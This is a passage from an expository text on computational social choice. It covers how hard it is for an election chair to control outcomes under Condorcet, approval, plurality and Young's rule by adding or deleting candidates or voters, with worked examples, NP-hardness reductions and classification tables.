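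This argument works even for a rule that never elects anybody. Under most rules a stronger result holds, and neither problem's set of yes-instances contains the other's. Suppose there are two candidates, *p* and *q*, and one voter, who prefers *p*. The vote is *pq* under Condorcet voting and {*p*} under approval voting, and *p* wins alone under both rules. If the chair can't change anything, the goals of making *p* win and stopping *q* from winning are met, but the goals of stopping *p* and making *q* win are not. This election settles 172 of the 322 comparisons.

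The two problems can still have the same answer for many instances. In the example with four approval ballots and two extra voters, both answers are yes, because a chair who may add both voters can let *a* win by doing nothing or stop *a* by adding both. If both problems use the same winner model and allow the same actions, at least one answer is always yes, since any action achieves either the constructive goal or the destructive one.

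### Why a rule may elect nobody

Pure social choice theory often requires at least one winner by definition, but most work in computational social choice doesn't. In a footnote to *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* (2012), Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton defend allowing an empty winner set. They call it a natural case that mirrors an election in which everybody wins, and argue that it is sometimes the appropriate result.

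Elections to the Baseball Hall of Fame in the United States can end without a winner. Members of the Baseball Writers' Association of America may each vote for up to ten of a few dozen nominees, and a nominee needs votes from at least 75% of the participating writers to be elected. Nobody reached that threshold in the 1945, 1950 and 1960 elections, and it would make little sense to say that the nominees who came closest had won.

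When Condorcet voting elects nobody, it is easier to leave an honour unawarded than an office vacant. A town that needs a mayor must do something, and what it does decides whether a destructive chair has succeeded. If the sitting mayor stays on until a new vote, an empty winner set doesn't help a chair who wants to remove that mayor. The formal model doesn't cover what happens after the winner set is determined. In that sense, Faliszewski et al. are right to call Condorcet voting "a quite legal election system", since their definition allows any subset of the candidates, including the empty set, as the result.

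Rules can therefore differ in two independent ways.

| | Never elects more than one | Can elect several |
|---|---|---|
| Always elects somebody | Ranked pairs | Approval voting |
| Can elect nobody | Condorcet voting | The Hall of Fame threshold |

The unique-winner and co-winner versions coincide in some columns but not in others, and the rival-by-rival procedure works without an extra question in only some rows.

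Condorcet voting elects nobody when there is no Condorcet winner. If it elected all the candidates instead, a candidate would still be the sole winner exactly when that candidate is the Condorcet winner, so every unique-winner problem about adding or deleting would keep its answers. In the co-winner model, however, a constructive chair could then succeed by creating a majority cycle, and a destructive chair no longer could.

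### Which model to use

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick used the unique-winner model in 1992, and most early work on control followed them. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe did so explicitly in *Anyone but Him* to make their results comparable, and in 2010 the model was still the most common choice in studies of control. It suits a contest for one office in which the chair can't count on winning a tie-break.

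In *Search versus Decision*, Hemaspaandra and colleagues call the co-winner model "clearly the more natural model" because the unique-winner model makes tie-breaking part of the definition of winning, and because studies of manipulation almost always use the co-winner model. In *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control*, Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton (2012) add that such tie-breaking is often arbitrary, especially when the election is symmetric, and can change the character of the voting rule. For example, with the ballots {*a*} and {*b*}, the candidates are symmetric and approval voting elects both, but the unique-winner model counts this as a defeat for whichever one the chair supports.

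The objection has less force if only one of them can take office, because a tie isn't yet a victory for either. The value of a tie then depends on who breaks it. According to *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?* (2013), many elections leave the tie-breaking rule unspecified or ambiguous, and the chair may decide. For a chair with that power, a tie is enough to elect *p*, as in the co-winner model, and also enough to stop *p*, as in the unique-winner model. Such a chair therefore needs a different model for each goal, and the rival-by-rival procedure connects these two problems. If a lottery breaks the tie instead, neither model is exact, because a candidate in a two-way tie has an even chance of taking office.

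The choice of winner model also affects elections with more than one round. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton recommend treating ties the same way throughout, pairing the unique-winner model with ties-eliminate and the co-winner model with ties-promote. They still follow the usual practice of studying both ways of handling first-round ties.

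## Adding and removing candidates

Under Condorcet and approval voting, a sole winner stays the sole winner when other candidates drop out. This property, called Unique-WARP, makes both systems immune to two kinds of control. Removing rivals can never make a sole winner lose, though it can help a candidate who isn't winning. Adding rivals can make a sole winner lose, but it can never make another candidate who was already running the sole winner.

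### Why a sole winner survives the loss of rivals

Suppose *p* is the sole winner among the candidates in C. Unique-WARP requires that, with the same voters, *p* also be the sole winner in any smaller group D drawn from C that contains *p*.

Under Condorcet voting, *p* wins in C because N(*p*, *d*) > N(*d*, *p*) for every rival *d*. These numbers depend only on how each voter ranks *p* against *d*, which doesn't change when other candidates are removed. So *p* still beats every rival in D. If D contains only *p*, then *p* wins because it has no rivals.

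Under approval voting, *p* still has the highest score in D because a candidate's score doesn't depend on who else is running.

A similar property, which economists call Property alpha or Chernoff's axiom, requires that any winner, tied or not, still wins when other candidates are removed. Approval voting satisfies it because removing candidates doesn't change the scores of those who remain. Condorcet voting satisfies it because it satisfies Unique-WARP and never has tied winners. A rule can have one property without the other. *Control in the Presence of Manipulators* (Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2013) mentions a rule that elects everybody if there are at least two candidates and nobody if there is only one. This rule satisfies Unique-WARP because it never has a sole winner, but it violates Property alpha because a tied winner loses once all the other candidates are removed.

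*Search versus Search for Collapsing Electoral Control Types* (Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2022) traces the name "Unique-WARP" to a misunderstanding. WARP stands for the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, a condition on consistent choice. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick mentioned WARP in their 1992 paper together with the requirement that winners stay winners, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues took that requirement to be the definition of WARP. But Amartya Sen had proved in 1971 that WARP is stronger and is equivalent to Property alpha plus a second condition. Sen's proof assumes that something is always chosen, so it doesn't carry over to rules that can elect nobody. Carleton and colleagues prefer the name Property Unique-alpha.

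### What a newcomer cannot do

Under a rule that satisfies Unique-WARP, adding candidates can never turn an existing candidate who isn't the sole winner into one. If *p*, who was running from the start, is the sole winner after the chair adds some candidates, then by Unique-WARP *p* is still the sole winner when those candidates are removed. So *p* was the sole winner before they were added.

The argument holds for any number of new candidates, and *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (2011) states the immunity for both limited and unlimited adding. The argument also applies when nobody yet knows how voters will rank the new candidates, as *New Candidates Welcome!* (2011) points out in its study of such elections.

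Fitzsimmons and colleagues observe that a rule satisfies Unique-WARP exactly when it is immune to constructive control by adding candidates, and exactly when it is immune to destructive control by deleting them. If a rule violates Unique-WARP, some candidate *p* is the sole winner but loses that status when certain rivals leave. A chair who wants to prevent *p* from being the sole winner can then delete those rivals, and a chair who starts without them can make *p* the sole winner by adding them. In the co-winner model, the same equivalences hold with Property alpha in place of Unique-WARP. Condorcet and approval voting satisfy both properties, so they have both immunities in both models.

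The immunity covers only candidates already running, because the formal problem requires the chair's favourite to be one of them. In the earlier example of a three-voter cycle, with the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, a fourth candidate *d* whom every voter ranks first becomes the Condorcet winner. But *a* still loses to *c*, *b* to *a*, and *c* to *b*, whoever enters. So if an election has no Condorcet winner, adding candidates can introduce one, but it can never make an original candidate the Condorcet winner. Likewise, a newcomer can overtake two candidates tied for first place under approval voting, but can't break the tie between them.

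For approval voting, all this assumes that voters approve of the same candidates no matter who else is running. Suppose three voters rank *a* > *b* > *c* and approve of *a* and *b*, while two voters approve only of *b*. Then *b* wins with five votes to three for *a* and none for *c*. If *c* drops out, the first three voters approve of everybody left, so their ballots no longer favour anyone. If they respond by withdrawing their approval of *b*, then *a* wins by 3 to 2, so removing a candidate with no votes has changed the sole winner.

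*Sincere-Strategy Preference-Based Approval Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control* (2008) studies a rule that combines approvals with rankings and makes adjustments of this kind. Standard approval voting is immune to eight of the twelve types of candidate control, which include splitting the candidates into groups. The combined rule lacks Unique-WARP and is susceptible to all twelve.

### How many rivals the chair must delete

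Condorcet and approval voting always elect the only candidate in a one-candidate election. Hemaspaandra and colleagues call such rules *voiced*. Under a voiced rule, a chair who may delete any number of candidates can make any candidate the sole winner by deleting all the others, so the only question is how few deletions are enough.

In Condorcet voting, the chair has to delete every rival who ties with or beats the chair's favourite *p*, because deleting other candidates doesn't change a rival's contest with *p*. Once these rivals are gone, *p* beats everyone who remains. The chair can find them by counting votes in the *m* − 1 pairwise contests between *p* and the other candidates, where *m* is the number of candidates. Control succeeds if there are at most *k* such rivals, where *k* is the limit on deletions, and otherwise it fails.

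In the three-voter cycle, each candidate loses to exactly one other, so one deletion is enough for any of them:

- deleting *c* makes *a* the Condorcet winner
- deleting *a* makes *b* the Condorcet winner
- deleting *b* makes *c* the Condorcet winner

The 2021 council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis had such a cycle among its top three candidates, Robin Wonsley Worlobah, Yusra Arab and Cam Gordon. If Worlobah had withdrawn and the voters' other preferences had stayed the same, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. Under the same assumption, Worlobah would have been the Condorcet winner if Gordon had withdrawn, and Gordon would have been if Arab had withdrawn.

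Candidates in a cycle can need different numbers of deletions to win, as in Zorn's election with seven voters. Candidate *a* loses only to *b*, and *b* loses only to *c*, so each needs one deletion. But *c* loses to *a* and *d*, and *d* loses to *a* and *b*, so *c* and *d* need two each.

These numbers add up to six, the number of pairwise contests among four candidates. In an election without ties, each contest has one loser, who can be elected only if the winner is removed. The removals needed to elect each of the *m* candidates therefore add up to *m*(*m* − 1)/2. (A tie counts twice, since each of the two candidates needs the other to leave.) If the majority preferences form a ranking, the numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *m* − 1. A cycle spreads the same total more evenly, so every candidate needs at least one removal, but the weakest may need fewer than in a ranking. With three candidates,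 the numbers change from 0, 1 and 2 to 1, 1 and 1.

Under approval voting, a chair who wants a favourite to be the sole winner must delete every rival whose score is at least as high as the favourite's. Suppose that 12 voters give *a* nine approvals, *b* and *c* seven each, *d* four and *e* two. The chair must delete *a* and *b* to make *c* the sole winner, *a*, *b* and *c* to make *d* the sole winner, and all four rivals to make *e* the sole winner.

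A chair who accepts a shared victory can leave tied rivals in place, and so only has to delete *a* to make *c* a winner. Under Condorcet voting, it makes no difference whether a shared victory counts.

The method shows whether control is possible and finds the smallest set of candidates to delete. Hemaspaandra and colleagues call a rule *certifiably vulnerable* when a fast algorithm can do this. They prove that approval voting is certifiably vulnerable, and note that the same result for Condorcet voting follows from the algorithm in the 1992 paper.

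### One spoiler is enough

Destructive control is even simpler when the chair adds candidates. Suppose *c* is the Condorcet winner and the chair has a pool of possible spoilers. If one of them ties with or beats *c*, the chair can add that candidate and *c* no longer wins. If none does, control is impossible, because *c* would still beat everyone even if the whole pool entered. The chair therefore never needs more than one spoiler. Adding others can't undo the effect, because by Unique-WARP a candidate who isn't the sole winner can't become the sole winner when more candidates enter.

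Under approval voting, the chair needs one spoiler whose score is at least as high as the sole winner's. In the co-winner model, the spoiler's score must be strictly higher.

A successful spoiler under Condorcet voting can be unpopular. In the seven-voter election from the first section, *c* beats *a* and *b* by 4 to 3 each. Suppose the pool contains a candidate *d*. The three voters who put *c* first rank *d* last, and the other four rank *d* just above *c*:

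- two voters rank *c* > *a* > *b* > *d*
- one voter ranks *c* > *b* > *a* > *d*
- one voter ranks *b* > *a* > *d* > *c*
- one voter ranks *b* > *d* > *c* > *a*
- one voter ranks *a* > *b* > *d* > *c*
- one voter ranks *a* > *d* > *c* > *b*

No voter ranks *d* first, and *d* loses to both *a* and *b* by 6 to 1. But *d* beats *c* by 4 to 3, so *c* is no longer the Condorcet winner. The chair has stopped *c* from winning, but no other candidate wins either, because *c* still beats *a*, and *a* beats both *b* and *d*.

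Under approval voting, if adding candidates unseats *c* as the only winner, the new winners are all newcomers, except that *c* may tie with them. This is because *c* has more approvals than every other original candidate, and a newcomer needs at least as many as *c* to unseat *c*. The chair therefore has to find somebody at least as popular as *c*. Under Condorcet voting, the chair needs only a candidate whom a bare majority prefers to *c*, even if that candidate couldn't win.

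### Adding and deleting as opposites

The results for adding and deleting mirror each other because one action undoes the other. Take any two elections with the same voters, where the larger has all the candidates of the smaller one and some more, and let *p* run in both. If *p* is the sole winner in only one of them, moving between the two changes the result, and each direction is a successful act of control:

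| Where *p* is the sole winner | Adding the extra candidates | Deleting the extra candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the larger election | Constructive control succeeds | Destructive control succeeds |
| Only in the smaller election | Destructive control succeeds | Constructive control succeeds |

A rule is susceptible to a type of control if that control succeeds in even one election. A rule is therefore susceptible to constructive control by adding candidates exactly when it is susceptible to destructive control by deleting them, and to constructive control by deleting candidates exactly when it is susceptible to destructive control by adding them. Hemaspaandra and colleagues state both equivalences in a theorem and omit the proof as easy.

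Unique-WARP rules out the situation in the first row. The situation in the second row occurs under every voiced rule, because with two candidates, at least one isn't the sole winner and becomes the sole winner when the other leaves. No voiced rule can therefore be immune to more than two of these four kinds of control, and Condorcet and approval voting are immune to exactly two. The next table gives the classification in the unique-winner model, with each pair of linked kinds in adjacent rows.

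| Kind of control | Condorcet | Approval | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive, adding candidates | Immune | Immune | Resistant |
| Destructive, deleting candidates | Immune | Immune | Resistant |
| Constructive, deleting candidates | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Resistant |
| Destructive, adding candidates | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Resistant |

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved the constructive results for Condorcet and plurality voting, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved the rest. In the approval and Condorcet columns, the chair either can't succeed or can find the best action by simple counting.

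The duality explains only why immunities come in pairs. The other entries for Condorcet and approval voting are "vulnerable" rather than "resistant" because there are simple algorithms for them, which work because each rival's contest with *p* can be settled separately. Other rules lack this independence, including some that always elect somebody and elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. One of these is Llull voting, which gives a candidate a point for each rival they beat or tie. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) reports that constructive control of Llull elections by adding candidates is NP-complete even with only eight voters.

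### Plurality voting

Plurality voting elects the candidates with the most first places, and it doesn't satisfy Unique-WARP. Hemaspaandra and colleagues give an example with seven voters:

- three voters rank *c* > *a* > *b* > *d*
- two voters rank *a* > *d* > *b* > *c*
- two voters rank *b* > *d* > *a* > *c*

Candidate *c* is the only winner, with three first places against two each for *a* and *b* and none for *d*. Deleting any one rival leaves *c* the only winner, because nobody else then has more than two first places. But deleting any two rivals makes *c* lose. If *b* and *d* leave, for example, the two voters who put *b* first now put *a* first, and *a* beats *c* by 4 to 3.

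The same ballots show the opposite effect. If only *a* and *c* are running, *a* wins by 4 to 3. If *b* enters, *b* takes two first places from *a*, leaving *a* and *b* with 2 each and *c* with 3. Adding *b* therefore makes *c* the sole winner, although *c* would lose to any other candidate one-on-one. Under Condorcet voting, *a* wins all these elections because *a* beats each of the others one-on-one.

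Plurality fails the test because a voter's first choice depends on the whole list of candidates. If *b* and *d* withdrew but their names stayed on the ballots, the votes for *b* would be wasted and *c* would still beat *a* by 3 to 2. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) distinguishes this from removing the names from the ballots, which is the method used in studies of control.

Since each added candidate can take votes from several others, the chair can't judge spoilers one at a time. Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that finding the right combination is NP-hard by a reduction from Hitting Set, an NP-complete problem. It starts with *m* items, *n* groups of items and a number *k*, and the question is whether some choice of at most *k* items includes at least one from every group. The reduction turns each item into a possible spoiler and adds two candidates, *c* and *w*, who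 are already running. Most voters put *c* or *w* first. For each group, 2(*k* + 1) voters rank the items of that group first and then *c*, so all their votes go to *c* unless one of those items enters. For each item, two voters rank it first and then *w*, so its entry costs *w* two votes. If the chair adds *t* items and leaves *g* groups without any, the sizes of the other blocks of voters ensure that *w* leads *c* by

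1 + 2(*k* − *t*) − 2(*k* + 1)*g*.

This is positive exactly when *g* = 0 and *t* ≤ *k*, and it can never be zero because it is odd. No item can tie or beat *c*. The chair can therefore stop *c* exactly when the chosen items solve the Hitting Set problem, so a fast algorithm for control would also solve Hitting Set.

With items 1, 2 and 3, the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and *k* = 1, item 2 alone solves the problem. The construction then has 43 voters, of whom 16 rank *c* first and *w* second, 13 rank *w* first and *c* second, eight vote for the groups and six vote for single items.

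| Spoilers who enter | First places for *c* | First places for *w* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 19 | *c* |
| Item 1 | 20 | 17 | *c* |
| Item 2 | 16 | 17 | *w* |
| Items 1 and 3 | 16 | 15 | *c* |
| All three | 16 | 13 | *c* |

Items 1 and 3 also cover both groups, but adding them takes too many votes from *w*. Adding all the spoilers fails for the same reason. Under Condorcet or approval voting, though, a chair with an unlimited budget could always add the whole pool, because extra spoilers never help *c*.

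The same votes show that destructive control by deleting candidates is hard. All the items now run from the start, and the chair may delete up to *m* − *k* candidates. In the example, the limit is two, and the chair stops *c* by deleting items 1 and 3.

Bui and colleagues proved in 2025 that destructive control by deleting candidates stays NP-complete under plurality voting even if the chair may delete any number of rivals. The chair can then trivially make *c* win by deleting all of them, but it is hard to work out whether deletions can stop *c* from winning.

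Constructive deletion, which means deleting candidates to make a chosen one win, is also hard under plurality when the number of deletions is limited. Deleting every rival always works, but it may remove far more candidates than necessary. Bui and colleagues show that, if a conjecture about random hypergraphs holds, no fast algorithm can always stay within a fixed multiple of the smallest number of deletions. For Condorcet and approval voting, a simple count gives the smallest number exactly.

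## Adding and removing voters

Under Condorcet or approval voting, adding or deleting a voter can change the results of all the contests between candidates at once, whereas adding or deleting candidates leaves the results among the others unchanged. Each voter has an opinion on every candidate, so a voter who helps the chair's favourite *p* against one rival may hurt *p* against another. The chair needs a set of voters that leaves *p* ahead of every rival, and sometimes no such set exists.

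### When no set of voters works

If every voter ranks *d* above *p*, then *d* beats *p* in any group of voters the chair keeps, so *p* cannot become a Condorcet winner. If at least one voter ranks *p* first, the chair can make *p* the Condorcet winner by deleting all the other voters. Most hard instances fit neither case.

The general condition is a system of inequalities, one for each rival. Suppose the chair may delete voters. For each voter *v*, let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the chair keeps *v* and 0 if not. Let *t*ᵥ(*d*) be +1 if *v* prefers *p* to *d* and −1 if *v* prefers *d* to *p*. Then *p* is the Condorcet winner among the voters who remain exactly when, for every rival *d*,

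the sum of *t*ᵥ(*d*) × *x*ᵥ over all voters *v* is at least 1.

If the chair may delete at most *k* of the *n* voters, the sum of the *x*ᵥ must also be at least *n* − *k*. When the chair adds voters instead, the registered voters contribute a fixed amount, N(*p*, *d*) − N(*d*, *p*), to each inequality, and there is one yes/no variable for each voter in the pool. Approval voting has the same inequalities, except that *t*ᵥ(*d*) is 0 when *v* approves of both *p* and *d* or of neither.

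Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann (2014), in *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming*, write deletion problems in this way and look for the largest set of voters the chair can keep. They point out that under a strict-dominance requirement the system may have no solution. This is because the right-hand side is 1. If it were 0, which would allow ties, the chair could always delete every voter, since all the sums would then be 0. Deleting everybody works under approval voting, as Bui and colleagues remark, but only in the co-winner model, because with no voters left all candidates tie at zero and nobody is the sole winner.

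One way to prove that *p* cannot win is to add up the inequalities, which require *p* to beat each rival by at least one vote. Suppose two voters rank *a* > *p* > *b* and *b* > *p* > *a*. Each contributes +1 to one of *p*'s margins and −1 to the other, so the two margins add up to 0 for any group of these voters and cannot both be at least 1. More generally, give the rivals nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If the rivals ranked above *p* have a combined weight of at least one half on every ballot, then no group of these voters makes *p* the Condorcet winner. For example, if every voter ranks *d* above *p*, all the weight can go on *d*.

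With three candidates, putting half the weight on each rival shows that *p* needs at least one first place to beat both. With four candidates, *p* can beat every rival without any first places. For example, if three voters rank *a* > *p* > *b* > *d*, *b* > *p* > *a* > *d* and *d* > *p* > *a* > *b*, then *p* beats each rival by 2 to 1.

If no such weights exist, there is always a solution in which the chair may count some ballots more than once. But a real chair can only keep a voter or delete one. Consider these four ballots:

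1. *a* > *p* > *b* > *d* > *e*
2. *d* > *e* > *p* > *a* > *b*
3. *b* > *e* > *p* > *a* > *d*
4. *b* > *d* > *p* > *a* > *e*

If ballot 1 counted twice, *p* would beat every rival by 3 to 2, but with each ballot counting at most once, *p* cannot be the Condorcet winner of any group of these voters. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the chair keeps voter *i* and 0 otherwise. Adding the inequalities for *p* to beat *b* and *d* cancels voters 2 and 3 and leaves 2*x*₁ − 2*x*₄ ≥ 2, so the chair must keep voter 1 and delete voter 4. In the same way, the inequalities for *b* and *e* rule out voter 3, and those for *d* and *e* rule out voter 2. That leaves only voter 1, who prefers *a* to *p*.

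The test for approval voting is much simpler. The chair can make *p* the sole winner by deleting voters exactly when, for each rival *d*, at least one voter approves of *p* but not of *d*. Deleting everyone who does not approve of *p* then works, because every remaining voter approves of *p* and no rival has the approval of all of them. If everyone who approves of *p* also approves of *d*, then *d* has at least as many votes as *p* whichever voters the chair deletes.

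### The price of a strict victory

In the three-voter cycle *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, candidate *a* beats *b* by 2 to 1 and loses to *c* by 2 to 1. The table lists what happens to *a* when the chair deletes voters or adds voters who rank *a* first.

| Action | *a* against *b* | *a* against *c* | Status of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2–1 | 1–2 | Loses to *c* |
| Delete *bca* | 2–0 | 1–1 | Weak Condorcet winner |
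| Delete *cab* | 1–1 | 1–1 | Weak Condorcet winner |
| Delete *bca* and *cab* | 1–0 | 1–0 | Condorcet winner |
| Add one voter | 3–1 | 2–2 | Weak Condorcet winner |
| Add two voters | 4–1 | 3–2 | Condorcet winner |

Deleting or adding one voter is enough under a rule that accepts ties, but Condorcet voting requires two because it counts only strict wins. One change leaves an even number of voters, which makes ties possible.

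When the chair can add any number of voters who rank *p* first, a strict victory takes exactly one more voter than a tie. Each added voter improves *p*'s margin against every rival by one vote, so if *p*'s worst defeat is by *g* votes, *g* new voters turn it into a tie and *g* + 1 into a victory. How the new voters rank the other candidates doesn't matter (*Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type*, 2010).

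The maximin rule ranks candidates by how few new voters they need to become the Condorcet winner. Among *n* voters, a candidate who has a maximin score of *s* and isn't yet the Condorcet winner needs *n* − 2*s* + 1 new voters. In Zorn's election with seven voters, *b* has a score of three and needs two new voters. The other candidates score two or less, so they need at least four.

When the chair deletes voters, no fixed number of extra deletions is always enough to turn a weak Condorcet winner into a Condorcet winner. With the two ballots *a* > *p* > *b* and *b* > *p* > *a*, candidate *p* ties with both rivals and is a weak Condorcet winner before any deletions. But no deletion can make *p* the Condorcet winner, since neither voter ranks *p* first.

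### Why choosing voters is hard under approval voting

Hemaspaandra and her co-authors proved that approval voting is resistant to constructive control by adding voters. Their proof uses Exact Cover by Three-Sets, an NP-complete problem. Given 3*k* elements and a list of triples of these elements, the problem is to decide whether some *k* of the triples contain every element exactly once.

Suppose there are nine elements, so *k* = 3, and the triples are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. In the corresponding election, the candidates are the nine elements and the chair's favourite, *p*. The only registered voter approves of all nine elements but not of *p*. The pool contains one voter for each triple, who approves of *p* and the three elements in that triple. The chair may add up to three voters.

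| Triples of the added voters | Score of *p* | Scores of the elements | Winner set |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} | 3 | 2 each | {*p*} |
| {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {7, 8, 9} | 3 | 3 for element 3, 1 for element 6, 2 for the others | {*p*, 3} |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} | 2 | 2 for elements 1 to 6, 1 for the others | {*p*, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} |

Only an exact cover makes *p* the sole winner:

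1. If the chair adds one or two voters, *p* has at most two votes. Any element in one of their triples also has at least two, counting the registered voter, so *p* doesn't win alone.
2. If the chair adds three voters, *p* has three votes. An element that appears in two of the triples also has at least three, which spoils the sole victory.
3. The three triples must therefore not overlap. Together they have nine places for nine elements, so each element appears exactly once.

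For larger problems the construction has *k* − 2 registered voters instead of one. A fast algorithm for control by adding voters would thus solve every instance of Exact Cover by Three-Sets. Four triples can be checked by hand, but with 90 elements and 100 triples there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30 of the triples.

The problem is NP-complete whether or not a shared victory counts. In the proof, an overlap fails because it produces a tie, so the second row of the table would count as a success in the co-winner model. A small change repairs the proof. With two registered voters who approve of all nine elements, each element starts with two votes. An exact cover then brings every element to three, level with *p*, while an overlap brings some element to four.

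For deleting voters, Hemaspaandra and colleagues start from an election in which all the candidates tie. Each triple again has a voter, but this voter approves of the triple's three elements and not of *p*. An equal number of other voters all approve of *p*, and also approve of enough elements to bring each element's score up to *p*'s. The chair may delete at most *k* voters. For *p* to win alone, every element must lose at least one vote, and *k* triples can contain all 3*k* elements only if they form an exact cover.

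### Condorcet voting without any limit on the chair

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1992 that constructive control by adding voters is NP-complete under Condorcet voting. Condorcet voting is also resistant to constructive control by deleting voters. Bui and colleagues strengthened both results by removing the limit on how many voters the chair may add or delete.

The proof for adding voters modifies the 1992 proof, which also uses exact covers. With nine elements, the candidates are the elements, the favourite *p* and an extra candidate *q*. Two registered voters rank the nine elements first, then *p*, then *q*. Two others rank *p* first, then *q*, then the elements. So *p* ties 2–2 with every element and beats *q* 4–0. The pool again has one voter for each triple, who ranks its three elements first, then *q*, then *p*, then the other six.

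If the chair adds three voters whose triples form an exact cover, *p* gains two votes against each element and the element gains one, so *p* wins each contest 4–3. All three new voters prefer *q* to *p*, which cuts *p*'s lead over *q* to 4–3. A fourth addition would tie *p* and *q*, so *q* in effect limits the chair to three additions, although the problem sets no limit. If two of the three added voters have overlapping triples, *p* loses 3–4 to an element they share. If the chair adds only one or two voters, *p* at best ties 3–3 with some of the elements in their triples.

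Bui and colleagues needed a new proof for deleting voters, because the existing one depends on the limit. They start from Hitting Set, which asks for at most *k* items that include at least one from every group. Each item has a voter, and there are also *k* + 1 special voters whom the chair must keep. Each special voter *i* has a rival *d*ᵢ, and there is one more rival, *e*. Without special voter *i*, every remaining voter ranks exactly one of *d*ᵢ and *e* above *p*. Putting half the weight on *d*ᵢ and half on *e* then shows that *p* can't win.

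With all the special voters in place, *p* beats *e* only if the chair keeps at most *k* of the item voters. *p* beats the rivals *d*ᵢ only if the chair keeps at least *k*. The remaining candidates stand for the groups, and *p* beats all of them exactly when the *k* items whose voters stay include at least one from every group.

When the chair can delete any number of voters, deciding whether any set of deletions would succeed is NP-complete under Condorcet voting, whereas under approval voting the chair only needs to check one condition for each rival.

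### Closing one gap instead of all of them

Destructive control by adding or deleting voters is easy under both rules because the chair only has to break one of the inequalities that a constructive chair must satisfy all at once.

Suppose *c* is the Condorcet winner and the chair may delete voters. The algorithm of Hemaspaandra and colleagues finds the rival *d* that loses to *c* by the smallest margin and deletes that many voters who prefer *c* to *d*. For example, if *c* beats *a* by 60 to 40 and *b* by 55 to 45, deleting ten voters who prefer *c* to *b* produces a tie, and *c* is no longer the Condorcet winner. No smaller number works, because each deletion reduces *c*'s lead over any rival by at most one.

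Adding voters requires one more check, since the pool may not contain enough supporters of the closest rival. Suppose *c* leads *a* by three votes and *b* by five. If only two voters in the pool prefer *a* to *c*, but six prefer *b* to *c*, the chair has to add five of those six. The algorithm therefore considers only rivals with enough supporters in the pool and picks the one with the smallest deficit.

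The same two algorithms work for approval voting, using voters who approve of exactly one of the two candidates. In the co-winner model, a destructive chair needs a rival to overtake *c*, not just tie, which takes one more voter and may be impossible. With the ballots {*c*, *d*}, {*c*, *d*} and {*c*}, deleting the last voter makes *c* and *d* tie, but no deletion can put *d* ahead because everyone who approves of *d* also approves of *c*.

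| Kind of control | Condorcet | Approval | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive, adding voters | Resistant | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Constructive, deleting voters | Resistant | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Destructive, adding voters | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Destructive, deleting voters | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

Plurality voting is resistant to every kind of adding and deleting candidates but vulnerable to all four kinds of voter control. Each plurality vote counts for only one candidate, so the chair can deal with the rivals separately. If *p* has five first places, *a* has seven and *b* has six, the chair must delete five voters, three of *a*'s and two of *b*'s, to make *p* the only winner. Under approval and Condorcet voting, one ballot can count for several rivals at once, so the chair has to look for the combination of ballots with the most useful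 overlaps.

None of the voting systems considered here is immune to control by adding or removing voters, though some are immune to certain types of candidate control. Unique-WARP guarantees that a sole winner still wins when rival candidates are removed, but it doesn't apply when the winner's supporters are removed.

### Young's rule

In 1977 the economist H. Peyton Young turned the deletion problem into a voting rule, which elects the candidate who can be made a Condorcet winner by deleting the fewest voters. A candidate's Young score is the size of the largest group of voters in which that candidate is the Condorcet winner, and the candidate with the highest score wins. If there is already a Condorcet winner, that candidate wins because no voters need to be deleted. In the three-voter cycle every candidate has a score of one, so all three win.

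Checking whether a candidate's Young score is at least a given number is the same problem as checking whether constructive control by deleting voters can succeed within a given limit. Finding the winner also requires comparing all the candidates' scores. *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections* (Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel, 2001) shows that finding the winner is complete for the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could send a single batch of questions to an instant solver for NP problems. One batch is enough because the algorithm can ask, for every candidate and every possible score, whether the candidate reaches that score, and then compare the answers.

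Rothe and colleagues prove that the problem is as hard as any in this class by translating a comparison between two collections of sets into an election. The task is to decide whether one collection contains at least as many pairwise disjoint sets as the other. They build the votes so that each collection has a candidate whose Young score is one more than twice the maximum number of pairwise disjoint sets in that collection. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* reports that deciding whether a candidate is the only Young winner is equally hard.

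Finding the winners can be much easier if the rule accepts weak Condorcet winners. *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (2018) compares the weak and strict versions for voters with dichotomous preferences. The weak version takes polynomial time, because an election with these preferences always has a weak Condorcet winner and needs no deletions. The strict version is as hard as it is for rankings. In the all-tied election from the approval proof above, every candidate is already a weak Condorcet winner, but the number of deletions needed to put *p* strictly ahead depends on whether an exact cover exists.

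Elections under Young's rule are even harder for a chair to control. Just checking whether a proposed set of deletions works requires solving the winner problem. According to *Very Hard Electoral Control Problems* (2018), constructive control by adding or deleting voters under Young's rule is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Problems at this level ask whether some choice works against every possible reply, and most computer scientists believe the hardest of them are outside NP.

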